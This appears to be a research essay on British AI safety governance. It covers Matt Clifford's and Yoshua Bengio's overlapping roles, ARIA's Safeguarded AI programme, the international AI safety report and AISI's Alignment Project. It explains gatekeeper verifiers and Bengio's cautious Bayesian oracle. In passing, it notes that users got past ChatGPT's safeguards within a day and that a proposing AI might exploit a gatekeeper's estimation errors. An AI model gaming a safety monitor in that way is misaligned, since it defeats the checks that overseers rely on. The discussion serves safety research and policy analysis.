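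The government disputed that its priorities were so narrow. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that people had greatly exaggerated the divide between those worried about present harms and those worried about existential risks, and that many kinds of civil society groups had attended the summit. The makeup of the Taskforce's advisory board only partly supports this reply. Its members included security officials and a doctor as well as AI specialists, but the Taskforce did not describe any of them as an expert on discrimination, privacy or workers' rights.

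Clifford also rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the people meant to oversee it. He argued that the summit had put the extra scrutiny on a few very large companies and left small firms free to build products with those companies' models. This fairly answers the worry that large companies wanted rules that would hurt their smaller competitors. It is less convincing about the large companies' own influence over the government, because the testing depended on their willingness to take part.

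A more practical argument for relying on a small group was that few people both understood the technology and had the trust of the AI companies. Clifford came close to making it in his interview with TIME. He said governments had established ways of communicating with each other, but until 2023 had none for OpenAI and Anthropic. He was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies and believed he could help. The government lacked expertise of its own. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a researcher with experience of frontier AI when Hogarth arrived in June 2023.

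The government was short of technical knowledge, but within eleven weeks the Taskforce had recruited researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI. It could presumably have found other advisers too, so a lack of experts does not fully explain why one person held so many posts.

Trust was probably harder to replace. The government needed companies to share their models voluntarily, and they were more likely to agree if someone they knew asked. But these relationships were also part of what worried the critics, since a negotiator who depends on good relations with a company may hesitate to ask for things it dislikes.

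Complaints about Clifford continued after Sunak left office. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* recounted criticism from 2024 that he had too much influence for someone unelected. Others attributed his access to his warm manner and understanding of how to work with politicians. If they were right, hiring more AI researchers would not have reduced his influence much.

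## 2024: the report's chair becomes Safeguarded AI's scientific director

In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio became scientific director of Safeguarded AI, the programme David Dalrymple was running at ARIA. Bengio was chairing the international report at the time and had advised the Taskforce. He and Dalrymple had been collaborating for at least six months, partly because they had compared ideas at the summit, so ARIA had a sound scientific reason to appoint him. There is much less evidence of what he did for the programme afterwards.

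### How Bengio and Dalrymple came to work together

Bengio was looking for mathematical guarantees of safety before ARIA gave him a post. In December 2023, a month after the summit, he gave a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, in which he asked how developers could get such guarantees from Bayesian statistics, which weighs rival explanations by how well they fit the evidence. He developed the idea the following February in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an essay on his website. In it he called Dalrymple "my collaborator" and linked to the thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme he expected the British government to fund through ARIA. He wrote that the thesis described the kind of approach that interested them both.

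*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper published in May 2024 by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, gave a common name and structure to several research plans that its seventeen authors had been pursuing separately. Bengio was one of the core authors. Nora Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, helped lead the project's coordination.

The paper's acknowledgements contain the most direct evidence that the Bletchley summit affected research connected to Safeguarded AI. Bengio, Dalrymple and their co-authors Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark wrote that they had learned at the summit how similar their plans were, and called this "a key causal factor in this paper's creation".

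This effect came from bringing the right people together and didn't require anyone to hold two posts. The summit came too late to explain ARIA's choice of subject, but it may have affected who joined Dalrymple.

### What a guarantee needs

Dalrymple and colleagues began with the limits of testing, AISI's main work. Testers can find dangerous behaviour in an AI model, but if they find none, the model may still be dangerous in ways they didn't think to check. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

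The paper's alternative has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

For example, an AI system might design DNA sequences for medical research. The world model would describe how different molecules cause disease, and the specification would rule out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper would run the verifier on each proposed sequence and let a machine make the DNA only if the risk was below the agreed limit. Some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't just stop, so they would need a trustworthy backup to take over.

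The paper grades each part from weak to strong. The weakest world models are simulators that nobody can see inside, while stronger ones are models that human experts have fully checked. Specifications range from the gut feelings of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Level 10 is a proof short enough for a person to check.

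The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model behind it. According to the paper, if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The real risk could be much lower, but the guarantee weakens with each step, so a proof covering a few minutes of operation is worth more than one that claims to cover a year.

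An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues gave two good replies: the model can include its own uncertainty, and every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argued that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form no one could inspect. They also acknowledge a similar problem with human behaviour, which may be impossible to model in a way that is both accurate and understandable.

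Specifications are also difficult to write. Engineers can define a collision or a power cut precisely, but a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about hard cases. If developers use a simpler measure instead, a capable system may satisfy it and still cause harm.

The authors wanted this research to continue alongside testing. They recommended funding both cheap methods, such as evaluations, and ambitious ones, because nobody knew how soon the strongest guarantees would become necessary. Bengio could therefore advise both AISI and Safeguarded AI without contradicting himself. In August 2024, he wrote in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests were useful and should be required by law, but were not enough.

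### Bengio's Cautious Scientist

Bengio's own version of the idea, which ARIA called the Cautious Scientist agenda, focuses on what an AI system should do when it is uncertain how the world works. Ordinary training tends to produce a system that relies on a single explanation of the data, even when many others fit equally well, so the system can be confidently wrong about whether an action is dangerous. Bengio wants the system to consider all the plausible explanations and refuse an action if any of them predicts serious harm.

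Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned this into mathematics in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compared competing theories of the world to members of a committee, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Taking the committee's average view of a risk is unsafe, because the correct member may be in the minority. Listening to the most pessimistic member is safe but could rule out almost everything. They proposed listening to the most pessimistic member whose theory is still reasonably plausible given the evidence.

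In a made-up case, an AI system that manages an electricity grid proposes sending extra power down a line on a hot afternoon. There are three theories about this make of line. The gatekeeper blocks any action if it puts the risk of an overload above 5%.

| Theory | Weight after the evidence so far | Chance of overload if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 0.1% |
| Heat-sensitive | 25% | 2% |
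| Faulty | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average risk across the theories is 0.07% + 0.5% + 3%, or about 3.6%. A gatekeeper that used this average would allow the action despite a one-in-twenty chance that the line is faulty, in which case it will probably overload.

The cautious method first filters out implausible theories. It ranks the theories from most to least likely and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. "Faulty" has 5% of the total weight. If α is 0.04, "Faulty" stays in, the highest predicted risk is 60%, and the gatekeeper blocks the action. If α is 0.1, "Faulty" drops out, the highest predicted risk is 2%, from "Heat-sensitive", and the gatekeeper allows the action.

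A smaller α makes the system more cautious and the guarantee stronger. Bengio and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest prediction among the theories that count, as long as α is smaller than δ multiplied by the weight the true theory had before any evidence came in. If all three theories began with equal weights of one third, an α of 0.04 gives a guarantee that holds with almost 88% confidence, while an α of 0.1 gives just under 70%. The proof assumes that one of the theories on the list is correct, so the guarantee doesn't apply if the real problem is something nobody has thought of.

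New evidence can make the gatekeeper more permissive. Suppose engineers watch another line of the same make carry the same load without trouble. The chance of this was 99.9% under "Sound", 98% under "Heat-sensitive" and only 40% under "Faulty". Multiplying each weight by the matching chance and rescaling the weights to total 100% reduces "Faulty" from 5% to about 2%. This is below the cut-off even when α is 0.04, so the gatekeeper now allows the extra power.

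The paper also offers a simpler rule, which uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. On the original figures, it would pick "Faulty" and block the action. Its guarantee holds only if the observations are independent and come from a process that doesn't change, and only after enough observations, a number the theorem doesn't specify.

Bengio and his co-authors tried both rules in a small computer simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options, trying to earn a high reward, but the game ended in an "explosion" if any single reward went above a certain level. The agent had to learn from the rewards it received which options were dangerous. There were at most 1,024 theories, so the computer could calculate all the weights exactly. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each kind of safeguard.

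With a very small α, the agent rarely caused an explosion, but the safeguard rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as using the average risk, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The simulation was consistent with the mathematics but gave no strong reason to prefer the cautious method in practice. A real power grid would also have far too many possible theories to list.

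Bengio hopes to solve that problem by training neural networks to estimate the weights. In principle, more computing power would make the estimates more accurate, so safety would improve as AI systems became more powerful. But a network could overlook a plausible theory, which Bengio called the most serious danger in his February essay. The AI system proposing the actions might also learn to exploit mistakes in the network's estimates. Bengio and colleagues listed overcaution and estimation errors among the problems they had yet to solve.

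### How well the two agendas matched

ARIA justified the appointment by saying that Bengio's agenda aligned closely with Safeguarded AI. This was fair, because both approaches check each action before it takes effect, using a model of the world and an account of what counts as harm. Bengio's paper on the method also adopts the framework of the earlier joint paper and describes its contribution as a way to build the verifier.

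Bengio's and Dalrymple's approaches differed mainly in how much they required people to trust a neural network. In Bengio's version, the network learns the theories from data and estimates how likely each one is. Developers don't have to write a safety specification, but the method needs some source of information about harm. Dalrymple wanted an AI system to produce a mathematical proof that the risk stayed below the limit, and a simple program could then check the proof. Even an untrusted AI system could produce the proof, because the check would reveal a mistake.

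Bengio thought a proof would be better if someone could produce one. In his February essay, he described Dalrymple's plan as the stronger option and his own sampling methods as a more approximate way to reach the same goal. On the joint paper's scale, methods whose estimates become exact only with unlimited computing reach level 6, while a strong guarantee requires level 8. Bengio's method seems closer to level 6 when it relies on neural networks, although it would give a firmer limit if someone could calculate the weights exactly.

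The differences probably made Bengio more useful as an adviser. Formal proofs are hard to produce for systems as messy as a hospital or a supply chain, and Dalrymple's programme needed a way to build models of such systems from data. Bengio was an expert in machine learning, and ARIA wanted his advice on the parts of the programme that needed machine learning most.

### What the post involved

ARIA announced the appointment on 7 August 2024. Bengio would give "scientific and strategic advice across the full programme" to Dalrymple's team and to the researchers it funded. He would focus on two of the programme's technical areas. TA2 was to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper would need, and TA3 was to show that a gatekeeper could improve safety and performance in fields such as energy and clinical trials.

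ARIA's announcement does not mention Bengio's pay, working hours, length of appointment or any say over grants, and ARIA does not seem to have published these terms elsewhere. Bengio had a university job in Montreal and an international report to finish, so he probably gave the programme only a small part of his time. He may have been unpaid, as Dalrymple was when advising the Taskforce, but this is a guess.

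Bengio's involvement was most visible in TA2. ARIA wanted a new non-profit to carry out all the research in this area, and invited expressions of interest in the same month it appointed him. ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) named Dalrymple and Bengio as the team members who would particularly support the effort. The non-profit would have to be in Britain, attract leading machine learning researchers and find other funders before the programme ended. It would also need strong governance, including a diverse board.

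The competition opened the following spring. ARIA (2025) planned to pay for up to five teams to develop detailed proposals and then award one of the applicants £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget. Teams that missed the first deadline could send a short proposal by 17 August 2025. According to a listing on a jobs site run by Tech Nation, which supports British technology companies, successful late applicants would meet the programme team, "including the Scientific Director", to discuss their ideas before the final round.

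These meetings would have let Bengio influence the programme's largest grant. He could have encouraged one team to change its plans, or told Dalrymple afterwards that another didn't understand the problem. The listing describes the meetings as help for applicants and does not give him a vote or a role in scoring proposals. No public record shows whether the meetings took place or what he advised. Any influence he had may have made little difference, because ARIA cancelled TA2 when it changed the programme's direction.

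### His reputation and his contribution

ARIA used Bengio's name to promote the programme. As a new agency asking researchers to try an unproven approach, it had an obvious reason to advertise his support. It began its announcement by describing him as a world-renowned computer scientist and explaining that people often call his Turing Award the Nobel Prize of computing. It ended the newsletter version by inviting readers to apply for TA3 money or express interest in TA2. By December 2024 the programme's page also had a paragraph welcoming him.

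Some press coverage made the post sound more powerful than it was. Leonard wrote in *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio joins UK's Safeguarded AI programme*, an article for the technology site Computing, that Bengio had joined the project's "board". ARIA had described an advisory post supporting Dalrymple's work, and its announcement mentioned no board for the programme. AISI has used Bengio's name much as ARIA has, naming him on its website as its only example of an advisory board member.

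The strongest evidence of his scientific contribution concerns the period before he took the job. He helped to write the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI, and he publicly recommended Dalrymple's thesis while ARIA was still preparing to fund it. His paper on cautious decisions came out in the month of the appointment, so he must have done most of the work beforehand, and it does not list ARIA as an affiliation. The paper may still have helped the programme, but ARIA can't credit it to his appointment.

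The public evidence of Bengio's role from August 2024 onwards is mainly the TA2 documents, which show that ARIA expected him to help and to meet applicants. He may well have done more in private. He and Dalrymple had been exchanging ideas since at least early 2024, and it would be strange if they had stopped when Bengio formally joined the programme. But there is no published example of ARIA changing a technical plan because of something Bengio said as scientific director.

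There is also no known case of him using the post to connect ARIA with AISI, though he was well placed to do so because he understood both kinds of work. An AISI team that found a weakness in its tests, for example, could have suggested a problem for Safeguarded AI to work on.

### LawZero and the end of the post

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that develops AI systems meant to be safe by design. Its main project, Scientist AI, continues the work he described in his February 2024 essay. He became the non-profit's president and scientific director, so for a time he seems to have been scientific director of both LawZero and Safeguarded AI, which work on closely related ideas. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect its research from market and government pressure.

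Like LawZero, the organisation ARIA wanted for TA2 was to be a non-profit where machine learning researchers would build AI systems that could offer some guarantee of safety. LawZero already existed while the TA2 competition was open, and announced a grant from the Gates Foundation on 25 August, more than a month before the deadline for the £18 million award (LawZero, 2025).

According to Tech Nation's listing for the final round, the award had to go to a non-profit based in Britain, so LawZero, a Canadian organisation, could not have received it directly. However, ARIA also welcomed existing organisations that wanted to set up an affiliated non-profit, so LawZero could perhaps have created a British branch and applied. There is no sign that it did. If it had, Bengio would have needed to withdraw from any part in choosing the winner. Even without an application, he had an interest to declare,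 because he was advising on a grant that could have created a competitor to LawZero for researchers and donors.

No ARIA grant to LawZero is publicly known. The World Economic Forum's *Yoshua Bengio*, a biography from July 2026, names the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Founders Pledge, "among others", as LawZero's supporters. ARIA could be one of the unnamed supporters, but an ARIA programme grant would normally be public. The known connection between the two organisations is therefore Bengio and the research he brought with him.

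It is unclear when, or whether, Bengio stopped being Safeguarded AI's scientific director. The Tech Nation listing suggests that someone still held the post in the summer of 2025, and there is no record of anyone but Bengio holding it. By 23 November 2026 the programme's page no longer mentioned him, though it carried a detailed notice about the change of programme director. ARIA does not appear to have announced that Bengio was leaving.

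His own descriptions of his work don't settle whether he still held the post. In October 2025 the title page of *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, a set of slides for a talk, listed his positions at the Université de Montréal, LawZero and Mila, but not at ARIA. LawZero's biography *Yoshua Bengio*, online that September, also left out ARIA. But ARIA had been offering applicants a meeting with its scientific director only weeks earlier. He may not have thought a part-time advisory post worth listing, so the omissions don't show that he had given it up.

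Bengio's post most likely lapsed quietly between late 2025 and November 2026. ARIA turned away from TA2 in late 2025 and later moved TA3 towards cybersecurity, so the work he had joined to advise on largely disappeared. His own research was also changing. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, he described a way to make AI systems honest by changing how developers train them. By then, ARIA was putting most of its effort into tools for proving that software is correct. Bengio could still have given useful advice on that work, but it was no longer as close to his own research.

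## 2024 to 2026: what the international report says about guaranteed-safe AI

Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2024) published an interim edition of the international report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. ARIA appointed Bengio scientific director of Safeguarded AI that August, and the UK government released the first full edition in January 2025. He had the final say over the wording of both editions, so the text might show whether he used the report to promote ARIA's approach. The writers described guaranteed-safe AI at greater length and more warmly in January, but they also told policymakers that it was still theoretical.

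### Who controls the text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out the rules for both editions. They gave a lot of power to the chair, Bengio, who decided the report's scope, appointed the writers and senior advisers, and settled the final wording. The expert panel had to meet at least twice for each report, and Bengio chaired its meetings. If he and the secretariat could not get the members to agree, he made the decision.

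A panel member who still disagreed could ask for the objection to appear in print. In the interim edition, only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He thought the tone was too negative, and he wanted more on human rights and on how generative AI affects society. No panel member recorded an objection to the passages on mathematical guarantees.

The writers were probably a better check on Bengio than the panel. They drafted the text under their own names, and none of them had co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the May 2024 paper in which Dalrymple, Bengio and others set out the approach. However, two of the paper's authors, Dalrymple and Stuart Russell, were senior advisers to the report, whose job was to direct and advise the writers. Dalrymple appeared in the list of contributors under ARIA's name and was running Safeguarded AI at the time, so the programme had a link to the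 report before Bengio joined the programme.

Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and a member of ARIA's board, was Britain's nominee to the panel for the interim edition. She could comment on the drafts like any other member, but had no power over the wording. By January 2025 Chris Johnson of DSIT had replaced her.

AISI supplied most of the secretariat. The January 2025 edition lists eight AISI staff and two from Mila. The secretariat collected the panel's comments, coordinated the resulting edits and advised Bengio on which writers to appoint. Bengio's team thanked AISI for its feedback on the interim edition and thanked its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, in the full one. The UK government promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home for the report.

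### The interim edition

The interim edition cited *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* at least five times. It gave one paragraph of about 120 words to designing AI systems with a measured level of safety, and mentioned the idea briefly elsewhere. For example, it reported that some researchers hoped to prove systems safe by checking outputs that people can interpret, without having to understand the inside of a neural network. It also noted that a mathematical proof could, in theory, cover every possible attack on a model, while testers have to look for attacks one at a time.

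The international report says that useful, provable guarantees "are not possible" with current general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It suggests combining several imperfect safeguards, so that if one fails another might still work.

Five citations is a lot for such a new paper. The interim edition was published on 17 May, according to *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, a notice from the technology trade association techUK. The paper came out the same month, so it was at most about two weeks old. The report's writers included influence in the scientific community among their criteria for a high-quality source, and a paper can hardly gain that in two weeks. They probably knew about the paper in time because the chair and two of the senior advisers had helped to write it.

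The report similarly cites new work by other contributors. The first item in its reference list is a May 2024 paper on AI-powered weapons co-written by Shayne Longpre, who was in the writing group. Scientists who write a review in a hurry tend to cite work they already know, including their own. The citations are good evidence that supporters of guaranteed-safe AI had access to the report, but weak evidence that Bengio gave his own paper special treatment.

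### What changed by January 2025

The writers finished the report's first full edition in December 2024, four months after Bengio began advising Safeguarded AI. The table compares that edition's main paragraph on guarantees, and the summary of the section containing it, with the interim versions.

| | Interim edition, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the main paragraph | About 120 words | About 305 words |
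| Length of the report before its references | 90 pages | 229 pages |
| Verdict on useful, provable guarantees for general-purpose AI | They "are not possible" at present | They "have yet to be demonstrated" |
| Summary of the section | Researchers are exploring provable safety, but many problems remain | Provable safety is still theoretical |
| Possible benefits | Guarantees might hold outside the conditions in which developers trained and tested the system | The same, plus more trustworthy and understandable conclusions, and a way to build useful AI systems that do not act on their own |

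The paragraph and the report both became about two and a half times as long. Most of the paragraph's new words explain how a safety specification, a world model and a verifier would work together, which the interim edition's main paragraph did not explain. The extra length is therefore weak evidence of favouritism.

The approach still received generous space for its stage of development. In the January 2025 edition, the paragraph on guarantees described no experiments, but it was longer than the passage of about 225 words in the same part on experiments in "scalable oversight", in which people use AI systems to help them judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers had tested scalable oversight on people and on AI systems, with some good results and some mixed ones.

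The change from "are not possible" to "have yet to be demonstrated" made the verdict more hopeful, but it may just have been a correction, since nobody had shown that guarantees were impossible. The new claims about benefits are harder to explain as a correction. The report stated as fact that the approach's conclusions "are more trustworthy, understandable, and verifiable" than those of traditional AI systems. Nobody had yet demonstrated the approach on a general-purpose system, so "could be" would have been more accurate than "are".

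One of the new suggested benefits is that the approach would allow people to build AI systems that advance science but don't act autonomously, and so stay easy to control. This is close to the Scientist AI that Bengio had been describing since early 2024. Safeguarded AI had a different emphasis, because its gatekeeper was meant for AI systems that did act. If Bengio influenced the report's wording here, he was probably promoting his own ideas more than ARIA's programme.

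Other passages in the January edition were less favourable. In their summary of the section, the writers advised policymakers to concentrate on finding and fixing new failures before they cause unacceptable harm, because provable safety was only theoretical. They also wrote that researchers had no practical way to obtain "even approximate guarantees". Guaranteed safety would need major technical advances and perhaps a different kind of AI system, so regulators would have to work on reducing the harm from existing systems. The updated discussion of attacks on AI models no longer mentioned mathematical proofs.

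The writers were more positive about safety cases, which are common in industries such as aviation. In a safety case, a developer makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a product's risks are below a regulator's limit. The argument doesn't have to be a mathematical proof. The writers thought safety cases could be useful to policymakers, though a developer might leave out important risks.

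A busy official would be more likely to read the summary than a technical paragraph almost 200 pages into the report, and would probably conclude from the summary that guarantees were a distant prospect. Bengio wouldn't have wanted to leave that impression if he were using the report to advertise Safeguarded AI.

The verdict also applied only to general-purpose AI. A gatekeeper for an electricity grid needs an accurate model of the grid, but it doesn't need to predict everything a general-purpose system might do elsewhere. Safeguarded AI could therefore succeed in a narrow setting even if the verdict was right. Someone promoting the programme would have had good reason to point this out, perhaps with one of ARIA's examples. The main paragraph doesn't use any of those examples or mention ARIA.

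### How much the comparison can show

ARIA's appointment of Bengio is only one possible reason for the more favourable paragraph. The writers had more time for the full edition, and Bengio had acknowledged in May that they had covered some issues only briefly or not at all. The field was also growing, and Bengio published new work on cautious AI systems in August 2024. Dalrymple or Russell could have suggested changes as senior advisers, but the published text doesn't show who proposed which sentence.

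The interim edition is also a poor baseline, because by May 2024 Bengio had already co-written the guaranteed-safe AI paper and publicly praised Dalrymple's plans. If he was inclined to favour the approach, he could have done so in both editions. Comparing them can show at most what changed after he joined ARIA, and his views seem to have changed little.

In the passages on guarantees, the writers did not name Safeguarded AI, use its examples or give policymakers a more hopeful summary. They might have done any of these if Bengio's post had made him an advocate for the programme. Their changes fit better with a chair who believed in a line of research and let some of his enthusiasm into one paragraph, which he could have done without working for ARIA.

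Dalrymple's role had apparently ended by the next full edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does not list him as a contributor, although it still lists Russell, and Bengio was still the chair. Dalrymple's absence may have had nothing to do with ARIA, because seven of the other 31 senior advisers from January 2025 are missing too.

### Whether Bengio declared the ARIA post

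The UK government's principles required reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". But the procedures didn't define interests, or specify who should record them and when someone should withdraw from a decision. They also let the chair settle any dispute over the content, with no exception for disputes about his own research.

The list of contributors in the January 2025 edition describes Bengio as a professor at the Université de Montréal and Mila. It gives ARIA as Dalrymple's affiliation but not as Bengio's. ARIA had announced Bengio's post to the press five months earlier, so he was hardly hiding it. He may have listed only his main employers, as academics usually do, and he may have told the secretariat about the post privately. But readers could not have learned from the list that the report's chair was advising a programme on one of the approaches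 under review.

In the interim edition, the writers put an asterisk beside any source published by an AI company, and any preprint with at least half its authors working for one. They did not mark sources written by the report's own contributors. A reader could therefore tell at a glance that a paper came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but not that the report's chair had helped to write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

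Bengio also kept private companies from contributing to the interim edition "to avoid conflicts of interest". He evidently took such conflicts seriously but associated them with business. His own interest was different. A scientist can badly want an idea to succeed without making money from it, and he had put his name to this approach as an author and then as an adviser.

He could have let a senior adviser from another institution make the final decision about the paragraph on guarantees. That would have been better than choosing Sören Mindermann, who was an obvious candidate as scientific lead but also worked at Mila.

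Applying the same rule to everyone would be impractical, because experts usually have a stake in the subjects they know best. A review by people with no such stake would probably be less accurate. Disclosing each contributor's other roles in a short note would have been much easier, and would have let readers judge for themselves.

### Arguments about the report's independence

Defenders of the report emphasise that scientists controlled the text. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the government's agreement to the scientists' "complete independence" was important to him. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government's web page for the first full edition, goes further, claiming there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

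That claim is too strong if taken literally. More accurately, governments and companies could try to persuade the writers but could not overrule them. Government nominees commented on the drafts, and AISI staff coordinated the edits. By January 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that had reviewed the text, and on its own page the government welcomes the "valuable input" of industry leaders. Even the interim edition had some business influence, because Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony to the panel.

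The panel was not a fully independent check either. According to the UK government, its members were also supposed to promote the report's findings in their own countries. That gave them some reason to prefer a report their governments would like, but also a reason to catch mistakes before they had to defend them.

AISI's role raises a more specific worry, since its staff helped produce a report that assessed the kind of testing AISI does. The writers don't seem to have softened their assessment. In the January 2025 edition, they called current evaluation methods immature and warned that a model could pass them and still be unsafe. They also wrote that it was unclear how far governments could scale up their testing. They did conclude that better evaluations would need a lot more time, money and access to models, which is convenient for a testing institute. But that conclusion was probably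 also true, so it is weak evidence that AISI influenced them.

Seoighe objected that the interim edition used such gloomy language that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and policymakers might then take the report less seriously. The edition stated that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. Seoighe accepted this but thought the general tone worked against it. His criticism would apply to a chair who worried too much about AI in general, whether or not he had a post at ARIA.

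In a more favourable outside assessment that year, a large group of authors writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, credited the report with accomplishing "a great deal in a short time" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). They argued that countries need a shared scientific picture of AI's risks before they can act together. Carnegie later became involved in the report. By January 2025 it had reviewed the text of the full edition, and one of its researchers, Jane Munga, was a senior adviser.

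### Whether AISI and ARIA used the report

The report could in principle have helped both bodies choose their research. When Britain commissioned it, Mila announced that the report would identify "areas of research priority" as well as summarise existing work.

AISI has presented the report partly as its own achievement. Its page *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which introduces the interim edition, describes that edition as "coordinated by AISI". AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, lists the publication alongside the release of the institute's testing software and the announcement of an office in San Francisco. AISI had a fair claim to some of the credit because its staff ran the secretariat.

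AISI and the report's writers did work together, but this didn't depend on Bengio's seat on AISI's advisory board. The government had agreed to provide a secretariat when it commissioned the report, and AISI could have hosted it under a different chair. The collaboration also doesn't show that AISI changed its research because of the report's findings. A plan for new tests that cited a gap identified in the report would be much better evidence of that than a list of achievements.

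The report can't have led ARIA to choose Safeguarded AI, since Dalrymple had set out the programme's thesis before the interim edition appeared. ARIA invested more in the approach a few months after the report called provable safety theoretical, when it opened the competition for TA2, the programme's machine learning work. ARIA was meant to back long shots, so it could accept everything the report said about guarantees and still think the work was worth funding, whereas an ordinary research funder might have waited.

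## 2025 to 2026: joint funding and Safeguarded AI's change of course

On 30 July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. ARIA was one of its backers, so the fund is the most likely example of real coordination between the two bodies. That autumn ARIA cancelled the largest grant it had planned for Safeguarded AI, and in 2026 it turned the programme towards cybersecurity. ARIA has explained both changes in some detail without mentioning AISI's work.

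### What ARIA gave to the Alignment Project

The fund started with more than £15 million. In a UK Government press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers invited more partners to offer research grants, cloud computing or investment in start-ups. Amazon Web Services was already offering up to £5 million of computing credits. The press release named ARIA as a backer but gave no figure for its contribution.

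Some of the other partners' contributions are easier to trace. OpenAI added £5.6 million in February 2026. CIFAR, a Canadian research funder, paid for four researchers' projects through its own AI safety programme, according to Amii (2026), an institute in Alberta where two of the four work. ARIA may have paid for particular projects in the same way, but AISI did not attribute any grant to ARIA when it announced the winners.

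ARIA probably gave money to the fund. The AI Security Institute's website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, includes ARIA in a coalition of "funders", and AISI had little reason to use that word for an organisation that had only offered encouragement. The two bodies also signed their collaboration agreement the month the fund launched, so the agreement may cover ARIA's contribution. ARIA could also have supplied reviewers, although neither body has mentioned any.

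The only publicly available contribution is a statement from Nora Ammann, then Safeguarded AI's technical specialist. She welcomed "opportunities to partner on developing mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances" for advanced AI, which she said would complement ARIA's programme. The word "opportunities" suggests she hoped for joint research but had not yet arranged any.

ARIA could have joined the coalition without help from Clifford or Bengio. UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, joined at the same time. Both funders answered to DSIT, whose officials could have approached them. Bengio had a role in the fund as an adviser to AISI, while Ammann spoke for ARIA.

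The joint funding may also have been brief. In February 2026 the UK Government promised a second round of grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and AISI expected the round to open that summer. By August, according to the fund's website, applications were closed and AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it planned other academic grants.

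### The fund's advisers and its first grants

At the launch, the government named seven members of the fund's advisory board: Bengio; the computer scientists Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln; the psychologist Marcelo Mattar; Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind; and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Bengio was the only member with a documented post at ARIA. The list gave his affiliations as his university and Mila and left out ARIA, as the international report had done six months earlier.

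Goldwasser's research is close to Safeguarded AI's. She has worked on AI models that prove their own answers correct, and ARIA included one of her papers in the reading list for its 2026 programme thesis. The overlap shows that AISI had an adviser who understood what the programme was trying to do, though ARIA could easily have found the paper without AISI's help.

More than 800 teams applied, and 60 won grants. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the 101 shortlisted proposals. One grant went to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, for its Scientist AI. AISI did not say whether the advisory board had any part in the selection.

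The LawZero project uses two AI components, one to propose hypotheses and the other to check them. This design resembles a gatekeeper, but the components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Safeguarded AI calls for formal proofs that a program can check. AISI was therefore funding Bengio's version of the idea, not ARIA's tools.

AISI funded Bengio's own work less than three months after ARIA announced that it would no longer fund a machine learning organisation. ARIA had dropped an area of research that Bengio was advising on, and the work AISI funded was in a neighbouring area. The timing was probably a coincidence, because AISI had launched its fund before ARIA cancelled the grant.

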